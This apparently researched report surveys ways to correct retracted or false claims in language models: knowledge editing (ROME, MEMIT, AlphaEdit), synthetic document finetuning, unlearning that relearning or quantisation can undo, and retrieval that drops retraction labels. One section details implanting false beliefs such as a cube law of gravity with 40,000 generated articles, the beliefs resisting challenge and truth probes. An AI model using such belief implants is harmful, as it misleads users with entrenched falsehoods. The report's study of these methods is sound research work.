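| No editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

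AlphaEdit did best on every measure, but the share of similar subjects for which the model gave the right answer still fell by 22 percentage points. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys. The guarantee is also approximate in practice, because few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues had to pick a cutoff.

### Why the scores are too generous

On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. Many other tests use teacher forcing, which is lenient because it gives the model the beginning of the correct answer and checks only whether it predicts the next token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that on zsRE questions an unedited Llama 3 model had answered wrongly, the model still predicted 37.6% of the correct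 answer's tokens under teacher forcing.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested edited models by letting them write out their answers and having another model judge them. After a long series of AlphaEdit changes, Llama 3.1 gave the new answer to 69.5% of zsRE questions and 55.5% of reworded ones. Fang and colleagues had reported 94.5% and 91.1% for Llama 3. The two studies used different model versions and numbers of edits, so the testing method may not explain the whole gap.

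Ren and colleagues found that editing worked even less well on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The table also includes SCR, a retrieval method that gives the model the new fact along with the question.

| Method | New answer, after a single edit | Consequences, after a single edit | New answer, after many edits | Consequences, after many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
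| No editing | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 8.9% | 46.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 41.9% | 90.0% | 45.3% |

In some cases the edited model began with the new answer, then reasoned its way back to the old one or invented an explanation to reconcile the two. *CRANE* (2026) reports similar problems in reasoning models that handle images and text. Edits deep enough to work on reworded questions also destroyed the format of the models' written reasoning.

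### Consequences that don't follow

The "consequences" columns show whether a model can use the new fact, for example by recognising the subject under another name or answering the question in reverse. After many AlphaEdit changes, the DeepSeek model gave the new answer 46% of the time but got only 7.6% of these follow-up questions right, barely more than before editing. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also found that editing methods did much worse on facts that follow logically from an edit than on the edited fact.

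"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the 2022 paper that introduced the ROME editing method, reported that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" left "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both took two edits. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

An edited model can also generate false details that fit the new fact. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. They warned that a model may generate plausible but false details even after a successful edit. Correcting one false claim this way may therefore introduce several others.

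Findings from research papers are harder to edit than the facts in these tests. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has only a subject, a relation and an object, while a clinical trial finding involves patients, a dose, a comparison group and a result. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit did much worse at editing events with several connected details than at editing simple facts.

### Damage after many edits

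The early methods failed over a long series of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. The model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse, and it lost some of the earlier edits, though with ROME it lost almost three times as many. Ren and colleagues found that their reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematics tests fell by 2.7 points after ten ROME edits and was almost zero after 100.

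AlphaEdit withstands many more edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced most of its original scores, then edited up to 10,000 facts. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also made models worse at general language tasks and changed which requests they refused. On newer model families, AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven, partly because the method assumes a particular internal layout.

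Even one edit for each of the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed would exceed the number of edits at which AlphaEdit's performance begins to decline. Most of these tests used small open models, and larger ones may tolerate more edits.

Ren and colleagues suggest a reason for the damage. A model's internal numbers vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an edit that is small overall can still be huge in a direction where they normally stay almost constant. They measure this as

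relative change = √n × |c| / σ

where *n* is the number of text samples, *c* is how far the edit pushes the numbers in a given direction, and *σ/√n* is how much they usually vary there. If they usually vary by 0.01 and an edit shifts them by 0.02, the relative change is 2, twice the normal variation. Later layers then have to work with numbers unlike any they received in training.

The explanation fits some methods better than others. As relative change grew, models edited with MEMIT and ROME became less likely to give the new answers, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.86. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be chance. Even the strong correlations don't prove the explanation, because the distortion and the failures could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other.

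### Implanting a claim with 40,000 articles

In synthetic document finetuning, engineers generate many articles that treat a claim as true and train the model further on them. Ordinary training determines which weights change. Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the model's instructions. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

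| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped the tariffs of April 2025 within days |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

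Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model believes an implanted claim, meaning that it treats the claim like something it learned in ordinary training. They examined how widely the model used the claim, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and how it represented the claim internally.

The researchers tested how widely a model used a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. For example, a model given the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and those trained on articles usually applied their claims, except for some claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Models edited with AlphaEdit usually did not. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers excluded any that were too ambiguous to classify.

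Only the models trained on articles kept repeating their claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model soon answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, and the AlphaEdit model had given that answer all along. The model trained on articles still answered that the amendment had passed. Giving a reasoning model more tokens to reason with, up to about 1,200, made almost no difference.

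Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

The internal test used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal numbers and classify statements as true or false. After the model was prompted or trained on articles, a standard probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all five claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes don't show that the model rejects the implanted claims, because the probe may have detected the style of the generated articles.

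AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, partly because the task did not suit it. Each claim came with several paragraphs of invented background, which the researchers had to break into single sentences with a short subject and a short object. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding that information makes the key less precise. More rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. AlphaEdit might have done better with plain one-sentence facts, but research findings are more like the claims that Slocum and colleagues used.

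The variety of the articles mattered more than how realistic they looked. When all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. The training also made models bring up the implanted subject in answers to loosely related questions. Adding 40,000 ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each article reduced this but did not remove it.

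Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 articles, which come to 20 million tokens at about 500 tokens each. Doing the same for one claim from each of the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed would take about $625,000 and 156 billion tokens. A large developer could afford this, and could probably use fewer articles for plausible claims. It is less clear whether one model can absorb thousands of changes. Slocum and colleagues put at most 40 claims into a single model, and 20 of those were true.

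### Correcting instead of implanting

These experiments mostly test how well a method can make a model state something false, so the results may not apply to replacing a false claim with a true one.

Correcting a false claim may be easier than implanting one. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting a claim worked better when the model already assigned it a higher probability. A true statement usually fits the rest of what a model has learned, whereas a false law of gravity contradicts much of it. The training data may also have included the correct version, even if the model rarely produces it.

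But a popular false claim has hundreds of articles repeating it. Most of the implanted claims had little or no such competition, because they often contradicted obscure events or technical details. The correct version of a research finding can also be less definite than the false one. "Vitamin E prevents heart disease" is easier to repeat than an account of which trials found no benefit, in which patients and at what dose.

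MEMIT's test with 10,000 zsRE facts is fairly close to a correction, since it added true answers to a model that had gotten most of the questions wrong. But a wrong answer to an obscure question may be only a guess, and replacing a guess is different from replacing a claim that appeared many times in the model's training data.

In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) tried to stop old answers from interfering with new ones. Their method calculates the change that would strengthen the old answer and subtracts part of it while adding the new answer. They try to keep what the two changes have in common, because the model needs that to write fluently. On 10,000 CounterFact edits, the method raised MEMIT's combined score only from 85.8 to 86.4 on GPT-J and left it at 78.2 on Llama 3. CounterFact's new answers are false, so this test didn't measure correction either. Like the other editing methods,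 this one needs a new answer to insert.

Some corrections, such as the overruling of *Roe v. Wade* and the European Union's corrected rule on testing plastics, provide a new claim to replace the old one. Knowledge editing suits these cases best, although a change in the law has so many consequences that after a single edit the model would probably still give old answers to related questions.

### What would replace the soy-label claim?

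To edit out the claim that soy labels spoil the taste of food, an engineer using ROME would have to complete a sentence such as "A label that mentions soy makes food taste …", and none of the obvious completions is right.

| New answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| "the same" | Nobody has shown that labels have no effect |
| "better" | Neither soy study supports this as a general claim |
| "unknown" | This is closer, but it leaves out the weak evidence that does exist |
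| "retracted" | A journal retracts a paper, not a taste |

The engineer could instead edit the model to describe Wansink and Park's 2002 article as retracted. This gives the edit a definite new answer, and if it succeeds, it might help when someone asks about the article. But ROME finds the key from the subject's name, so the edit would probably not change the model's advice to a snack company that asked about labels without mentioning the article.

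Probability theory gives a better idea of what the model should do. When someone learns of new evidence, the odds that a claim is true should change by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on the soy claim, and the experiment's result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The factor of two is only for illustration.

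| What the reader knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the experiment | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report of the experiment | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Both papers, wrongly counted as two experiments | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Both papers, and that one repeats the other | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| That the experiment should not count at all | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The retraction for overlap should therefore lower the confidence of a reader who had counted the experiment twice from 80% to 67%. Someone who distrusts all of Wansink's data would go back to 50%, their confidence without that evidence. Going below 50% would require evidence against the claim, such as the tomato-juice study.

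Editing methods don't aim for a result like 67%. ROME sets the new value to make the chosen answer as probable as possible, and the articles that Slocum and colleagues generated all treated their claim as settled. After the training, their standard probe also tended to classify the original fact as false. That would be right for a refuted claim but would go too far for soy labels.

A rational reader would also reconsider anything else they had concluded from the experiment, such as advice about packaging. Slocum and colleagues drew on philosophical work about belief, including a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, when they decided to test such indirect effects. Current edits rarely change these related conclusions, so the engineer would have to list and edit each one.

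People also find it hard to drop a false claim when nothing replaces it. In the warehouse-fire experiment, a replacement explanation reduced reliance on the false claim far more than a bare denial did. The soy-label claim has no such replacement.

Generated articles can hold more than a subject and an object, so they could explain why the journal retracted the 2002 paper and how weak the remaining evidence is. Slocum and colleagues didn't test an uncertain claim like this, so it isn't clear whether a model trained on such articles would describe the evidence accurately. This training also makes models mention the subject of the articles more often, so a chatbot might bring up soy labels with people who had never heard of the claim.

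## Can unlearning remove a false claim from a model?

Unlearning can stop a small model from giving a claim as its answer to particular questions, but the model often still gives the claim when the questions are reworded. If rewording doesn't bring the claim back, the model has usually lost other knowledge too. Unlearned facts can also return after further training or compression. Unlike knowledge editing, unlearning doesn't require a replacement claim, so it seems to suit retractions that leave a question open. For the same reason, it doesn't teach the model why the claim was rejected.

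### Retraining without the data

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something chooses a forget set, the examples the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the examples it should keep. Exact unlearning means deleting the forget set from the training data and training a new model on the rest. The new model has never seen the deleted examples, so the unlearning is correct by definition. But training a large model is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion, and journals retracted about 36 papers a day in 2023.

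Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model instead, to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition of "close". Training involves chance, such as the order of the texts, so each procedure can produce many different models. For any group *R* of possible models, the definition requires

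P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell which procedure had produced a model. Larger values allow larger differences. Methods that guarantee this need calculations that are not feasible for language models, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, so researchers compare test scores instead.

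Even exact unlearning can leave a claim in place. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise shapes. If a developer deletes two circles from the training data and retrains, the model still recognises them because the data contains other circles. The researchers call removing the effect of specific examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept. Retraining a model without the *Lancet* report on codeine would untrain the report, but the model would still learn the claim from the articles that repeated it. To remove the claim, the developer would have to find those articles too, which is also the main difficulty with filtering before training.

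### Making an answer less likely

Most approximate methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total = forget term + λ × retain term

In the simplest version, the forget term is the average of log p(answer | question) over the forget set, so it falls as the model assigns those answers lower probability. The retain term is the average of −log p(answer | question) over the retain set, which is the ordinary training loss. The number λ sets how much the retain set counts.

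Gradient difference applies both terms directly. Each step changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ + η × w_f × ∇L_forget − η × w_r × ∇L_retain

*L* is the ordinary loss on each set, and its gradient ∇*L* is the direction that raises the loss fastest. The step size is η, and *w_f* and *w_r* set the strength of the two terms. The plus term reverses training on the forget set, which makes its answers harder for the model to predict. The minus term is normal training on the material to keep. The two terms can work against each other because the same model weights help produce both sets of answers.

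Running training backwards has no natural stopping point. Cutting an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the forget term by 4.6, even though the model already rarely gave that answer. When Zhang and colleagues used the backward part alone, a method called gradient ascent, their model soon produced gibberish.

They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO), which eases off as it succeeds. Its forget term is

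(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where *p* is the answer's current probability, *p₀* is its probability before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the method eases off. This term can't fall below zero. Each example pushes on the weights as it would in gradient ascent, multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 0.3, the multiplier falls as follows:

| Current probability, compared with the original | Strength of the push |
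|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 |
| One tenth | 0.67 |
| One hundredth | 0.40 |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.12 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. They taught a model about all the authors, then tried to make it forget 10% of them. Only NPO with a retain term gave answers statistically close to those of a retrained model while keeping most of the model's other abilities. When asked about a forgotten author, the resulting model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts. Models trained to answer "I don't know" tended to give that answer to common-knowledge questions too.

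A low score on the forget set is not always good. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared several methods with exact retraining, using BBC news articles and a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights.

| Model | Score on the news to forget | Score on the news to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 32.6 | 55.3 |
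| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 34.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 51.8 | 44.4 |

The retrained model scored 32.6 on articles it had never seen, presumably from other knowledge and good guesses, so an unlearning method should aim for that score. Gradient ascent lowered the score to zero by ruining the model.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also point out that these forget terms specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. A wrong birthplace for an invented author does no harm, but a wrong answer about a drug may be a new false claim.

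### 141 claims from retracted papers

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on claims from retracted papers. They used the Retraction Watch database to identify retracted papers in Dolma, the public collection of text used to train the OLMo models. GPT-5 extracted the main claims and wrote as many as eight questions about each one: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion and reason, which asks whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. Quality checks left 141 claims from 91 papers. The researchers also built similar collections from computer science and medical papers.

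They then split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims, applied unlearning to one set, and tested the model on both. The model should fail on both sets if unlearning had removed the claims, but should still pass the set not used for unlearning if it had only suppressed certain answers.

The models were OLMo 3, with seven billion weights, and Llama 3, with eight billion. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, before and after unlearning. "Cited papers" means questions about claims in papers that the retracted papers cited. The model should keep these claims. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

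| Model and method | Set unlearned | Score on that set | Score on the other set | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| OLMo, NPO with a retain term | 1 | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 87.3 → 68.8 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
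| OLMo, NPO with a retain term | 2 | 84.6 → 83.1 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 87.2 | 58.8 → 58.4 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 2 | 76.2 → 59.2 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 83.7 → 87.0 | 64.8 → 63.4 |
| Llama, NPO with a retain term | 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama, NPO with a retain term | 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

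The top row shows most clearly that a claim can be suppressed without being removed. OLMo's score fell by 43 points on the questions it had unlearned and by only six on the others, while its other knowledge stayed intact. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns rather than the underlying claims.

That conclusion holds for most but not all of the runs. When OLMo unlearned the second set instead, its score fell by 33 points on the first set and by 19 points on the cited papers. In every run where the score on the other set fell by more than seven points, the model lost at least eight points on the cited papers or on MMLU. No run removed the claims from both sets of questions without also affecting other knowledge.

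Claims from widely cited papers seemed harder to remove. In the computer science collection, papers whose claims the model lost in both sets tended to have fewer citations than papers whose claims it lost only in the set it had unlearned. This fits the experiments on how models learn facts, in which models retained a fact better when it was repeated. Unlearning may therefore work worst on the retracted claims that have spread the furthest.

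### Removal or damage?

The seventh row of the table, where Llama unlearned the first set with NPO, looks most like a success because the score on the other set fell from 76.2 to 12.8. But Llama's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8 to 51.1. Guessing gives about 25, so Llama lost around a third of its advantage over guessing.

The method damaged much besides the claims, but general damage can't be the whole explanation. The score on the other set fell by 63 points, and no other score fell by nearly as much, except the one on the set Llama had unlearned. Llama's score on a separate science test barely changed, from 75.6 to 74.9.

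The claim scores are also too low to be explained by forgetting alone. The multiple-choice questions had four options, and the true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions had two. If the formats were about equally common, someone who knew nothing could expect to get 35% to 40% right by guessing. Llama got only 12.8% on the second set after unlearning the first, and 1.8% after unlearning the second. It may have learned to avoid the right answers, which would require still being able to recognize them, or it may have stopped answering in the expected form.

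A model steered away from a claim often asserts the opposite. In sample answers that Paul and colleagues print from the computer science collection, unlearned models called true statements false and replaced "substantial" with "near-zero". These answers count as successful forgetting on the benchmark. A model that unlearned the soy-label claim in this way would state that labels have no effect on taste, which nobody has shown. If it had really forgotten the experiment, it should express uncertainty about whether labels affect taste.

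The design of the questions may also make the forgetting look more contained than it was. After OLMo unlearned the first set of computer science questions with gradient difference, it got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, but none of the 101 in the other set. In the sample questions, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If the true statements mostly went into the first set and the false ones into the second, a model that had merely learned to answer "false" would produce this pattern without having lost the claims, and the second set could not detect the habit.

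Paul and colleagues also tested OLMo on ten multiple-choice questions, with the options in every possible order. Its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 47.5% after unlearning, which is still almost twice what guessing would give. They then measured the probability OLMo gave to the right answers to 50 open-ended questions. The average loss rose from 1.39 to 2.59, meaning the answers had become less likely but were far from gone.

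Both of these checks used computer science claims, and some of the 141 claims may be true. All the models in these studies were small by current standards. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models in one family forgot roughly as much as smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities, so the side effects may shrink with size.

### Forgotten facts that return

Many unlearned models recover facts after training on text that doesn't contain them, which they couldn't do if they had lost those facts completely. *BLUR* (2025) warns that ordinary finetuning can accidentally undo unlearning, and *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) lists several studies that found this in language models. A company that finetuned an unlearned model for customer service might therefore bring back a claim that the developer had suppressed.

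In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest why training on harmless data can restore what a model has unlearned. They made a model unlearn the names of some of TOFU's invented authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Questions with the same wording about other authors often restored the names, while questions about the same authors in a different form did little. Many of the forgotten answers had opened with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had suppressed that opening more than the names. Once the model relearned the opening, it produced the names again.

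*BLUR* had found that training on text about the same subject restored the most unlearned knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues argue that this comparison trained the model more on such text. When they equalised the amount of training, most of the advantage disappeared. They also found a partial remedy, which was to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The model then lost the names faster, kept more of its other knowledge and, after enough unlearning, did not recover the names from the harmless questions. Rewording might help with scientific claims too, since authors already state them in many ways.

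Training an unlearned model on the forget set is a harsher test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly relearned the forgotten information. A newer method resisted relearning better, but not as well as exact retraining.

Compressing a model after unlearning can bring back the removed facts without any further training. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits, called quantisation, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models unlearned with methods meant to protect their other knowledge kept an average of 21% of what they should have forgotten. After compression to four bits per weight, they kept 83%.

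The cause is rounding. Unlearning methods try to change the weights as little as possible, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the gap between the values that a compressed weight can take as

step = largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.33. With four bits, the step between stored values is 0.1, so both weights round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625, so the two values remain different after rounding. If most of the changes disappear, the compressed model is practically the same as the model before unlearning.

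More recent work confirms that compressing a model can restore what it had unlearned. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), a compressed model that had unlearned news articles with NPO and a retain term scored 53.7 on them, against 54.4 for a compressed model that had unlearned nothing. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, found almost complete recovery with existing methods in tests that included misinformation from Twitter. Both papers propose methods that make forgetting survive compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports another method whose forgetting mostly survived four-bit compression, though the model lost some general performance. The recovery therefore looks like a fault in particular methods that developers can fix, and they should test for it before they release a model.

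A forgotten fact may also be easy to work out from facts the model still has. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They made two small models unlearn 200 facts each, then had another model rate from 0 to 5 how well it could infer each fact from related ones that the unlearned model still accepted. They scored each method by the average of

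(rating before − rating after) / rating before

so a drop from 5 to 1 counts as 0.8. In most cases, this score was at least 20% lower than one based only on the fact itself.

Scientific claims have many such connections. A model might lose the claim that codeine in breast milk poisons babies but retain the information that the body turns codeine into morphine, that some mothers do this unusually fast, and that morphine passes into milk. It could easily reconstruct the claim from these facts. The amount of codeine in the baby's blood refutes the claim, but unlearning doesn't add this information to the model.

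### Undoing corrupted training

Unlearning research began mainly with privacy, where the deleted data is usually accurate. Retracted claims are closer to corrective unlearning, which tries to undo the effects of training data that someone has mislabelled or manipulated. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that retraining stops being the ideal here, because it leaves in any bad data that nobody has identified. Existing methods get worse quickly when the forget set contains less than 80% of the bad data:

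share identified = bad examples in the forget set / all bad examples

For a retracted paper, this share could be tiny. In the case study of a falsified clinical trial, researchers found 35 articles that described the trial's methods or results after its retraction. A developer who put only the trial report in the forget set would have identified 1 of these 36 documents, or about 3%. The 80% figure comes from experiments with manipulated data, not retracted science, so it isn't an exact threshold for retracted papers. But it suggests that a list of them would make a poor forget set on its own.

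A corrective method should also restore what the model knew before it learned the false claim. *RESTOR* (2024) tested this by training models on corrupted facts and then making them unlearn the corrupted texts. Gradient ascent often failed to restore the original facts, while preference-based methods, the family that includes NPO, did better. Restoration worked best for facts the model had been confident about before the corruption. It worked less well when the texts to unlearn contained a lot of irrelevant material.

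For many retracted findings, a model has no earlier, better-supported claim for unlearning to restore. This is the case for a model that learned about soy labels from Wansink's papers. Research articles are also hard to unlearn because they contain much besides the withdrawn claim.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for developers who no longer have the original training data. They briefly train a copy of the model on a small set of examples with similar corruption, measure how its weights change, and shift the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The method targets a type of corruption with a shared pattern, such as a consistent labelling error. A single false claim has no such pattern beyond its repetition in articles.

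### Forgetting or warning?

A model should completely forget someone's private address, because the developer wants it to say nothing about it. A false scientific claim is different because people will keep encountering it elsewhere, and some of them will ask a chatbot about it. Most articles that cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction, and most people who see a false story never see its correction.

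Suppose a patient pastes in one of the 1993 studies that linked vitamin E to fewer heart attacks and asks whether to start taking it. If unlearning had removed the whole controversy from the model, it would have only the study to go on, and the study looks convincing. A model that retained the claim and the later trials could explain that the trials found no benefit and why they are better evidence. Filtering a topic out of the training data leaves the same weakness, because the model can still use information in a prompt.

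To handle a retracted paper, a chatbot needs to know about the retraction, mention it, and no longer rely on the claim. Unlearning is meant to achieve only the last of these. Paul and colleagues' benchmark has the same gap, because it gives no credit for a warning. An answer such as "that paper was retracted" would get the same score as one that asserted the opposite of the claim.

Developers could train for warnings directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a type of forget term that rewards a chosen replacement answer, which in their experiments was "I don't know":

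−log p(replacement answer | question)

A developer could replace the retracted claim with a short account of the retraction and the remaining evidence. This is close to replacing one fact with another, except that the new text still mentions the old claim and can leave the question open.

Two results suggest that training a model to warn about retracted claims wouldn't be easy. Models trained to answer "I don't know" also gave that answer to ordinary questions, so a model trained to warn might start warning about sound papers. Yoon and colleagues also found that harmless further training reversed trained refusals even more easily than it reversed unlearning. If trained warnings work like refusals, they could disappear just as easily, leaving the false claim in the model.

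## Can retrieval give a model the correction when it answers?

Retrieval can put a correction in a model's prompt soon after a journal or court publishes it, without changing the model's weights. Recent models usually follow a document in their prompt, so the result depends mostly on which documents the search returns and whether they clearly label any retraction or correction. Many tools drop that label before the document reaches the model. Checking every paper against retraction records before the model answers can catch retracted papers it would otherwise cite, but not articles that seem sound and repeat those papers' claims.

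### One question, five steps

Suppose a snack company asks a chatbot whether the word "soy" on a packet makes food taste worse to shoppers. A retrieval system handles the question in five steps, and at any step it can lose the information that the 2002 soy-label paper was retracted.

| Step | What the program does | How the retraction can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Stores documents and their records | The stored copy dates from before April 2017, or the record has no retraction flag |
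| Search | Finds documents that resemble the question | It finds the paper but not the separate notice |
| Ranking | Sorts the results and keeps the top few | The notice scores too low to be kept |
| Reading | Copies text into the model's prompt | It copies the abstract without the label |
| Answer | The model writes a reply from the prompt and its weights | The model leaves out the label, or repeats the claim from parametric knowledge |

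If each of the five steps independently kept the warning 90% of the time, the warning would reach the user only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). A review article that repeats the soy finding has no warning at all, because the review itself hasn't been retracted.

### Old copies and missing flags

Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, searched three research tools for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. The publisher and PubMed had both clearly marked it as retracted. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF, unmarked. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Consensus showed no warning but linked to the publisher's marked page. Elicit's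 plain-text version contained the word "RETRACTED", but its summary did not.

Testing one paper isn't enough to rank the tools, but it shows that a label can disappear in the stored copy, the search record or the summary.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested AI research tools on two retracted papers from 2020, one famous and widely criticised, the other hardly discussed. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay reported that Ai2 ScholarQA warned about the famous paper but summarised the obscure one as if it were sound. Tay suspected that the tool had relied on criticism in articles citing the famous paper. Undermind caught the obscure paper's retraction but missed the famous one's, apparently because only the obscure paper's record had "RETRACTED" in its title. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT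 and Gemini, which search the open web, caught both retractions.

Even when a model receives a retraction label, its answer may omit it. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across the page to ChatGPT (running o3), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, and none of the summaries mentioned the retraction. Tay found that such tools often miss the stamp unless someone asks directly whether the paper was retracted. These were mid-2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

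### Why ranking favours the old claim

A search program scores each document by how closely it resembles the question. It may count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neither score measures whether the document's claim is still valid. The title of the 2002 paper, on whether soy labels bias taste, almost exactly matches the company's question, while the retraction notice is about overlap between two articles.

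*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem with overruled precedents, drug recalls and software patches. If someone asks whether a drug's approval is still valid, the search returns the approval document but misses the recall notice, because the notice uses different vocabulary. In a test collection of 2,300 documents about software security, a note announcing the fix for one flaw ranked 420th in the results, so a system that passed only the top ten to the model would have left it out.

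Many systems use a second program, a re-ranker, to re-sort the most promising results. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions such as who currently coaches a football club. Each question came with one Wikipedia passage that gave the current answer and 50 that did not. When a re-ranker put wrong passages above the right one, between 84% and 98% of those wrong passages were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with, so it is weaker evidence that re-rankers favor old text than it first appears.

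A re-ranker based on GPT-4o put the current passage in the top five about 99% of the time, but its average ranking score was 49 out of 100, about what it would get by always placing that passage second. The model answering the question would therefore usually receive the current answer with an outdated one above it.

Giving newer documents a ranking bonus helps but has a drawback. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over old and new versions of Wikipedia articles and measured how often each appeared in the top five results.

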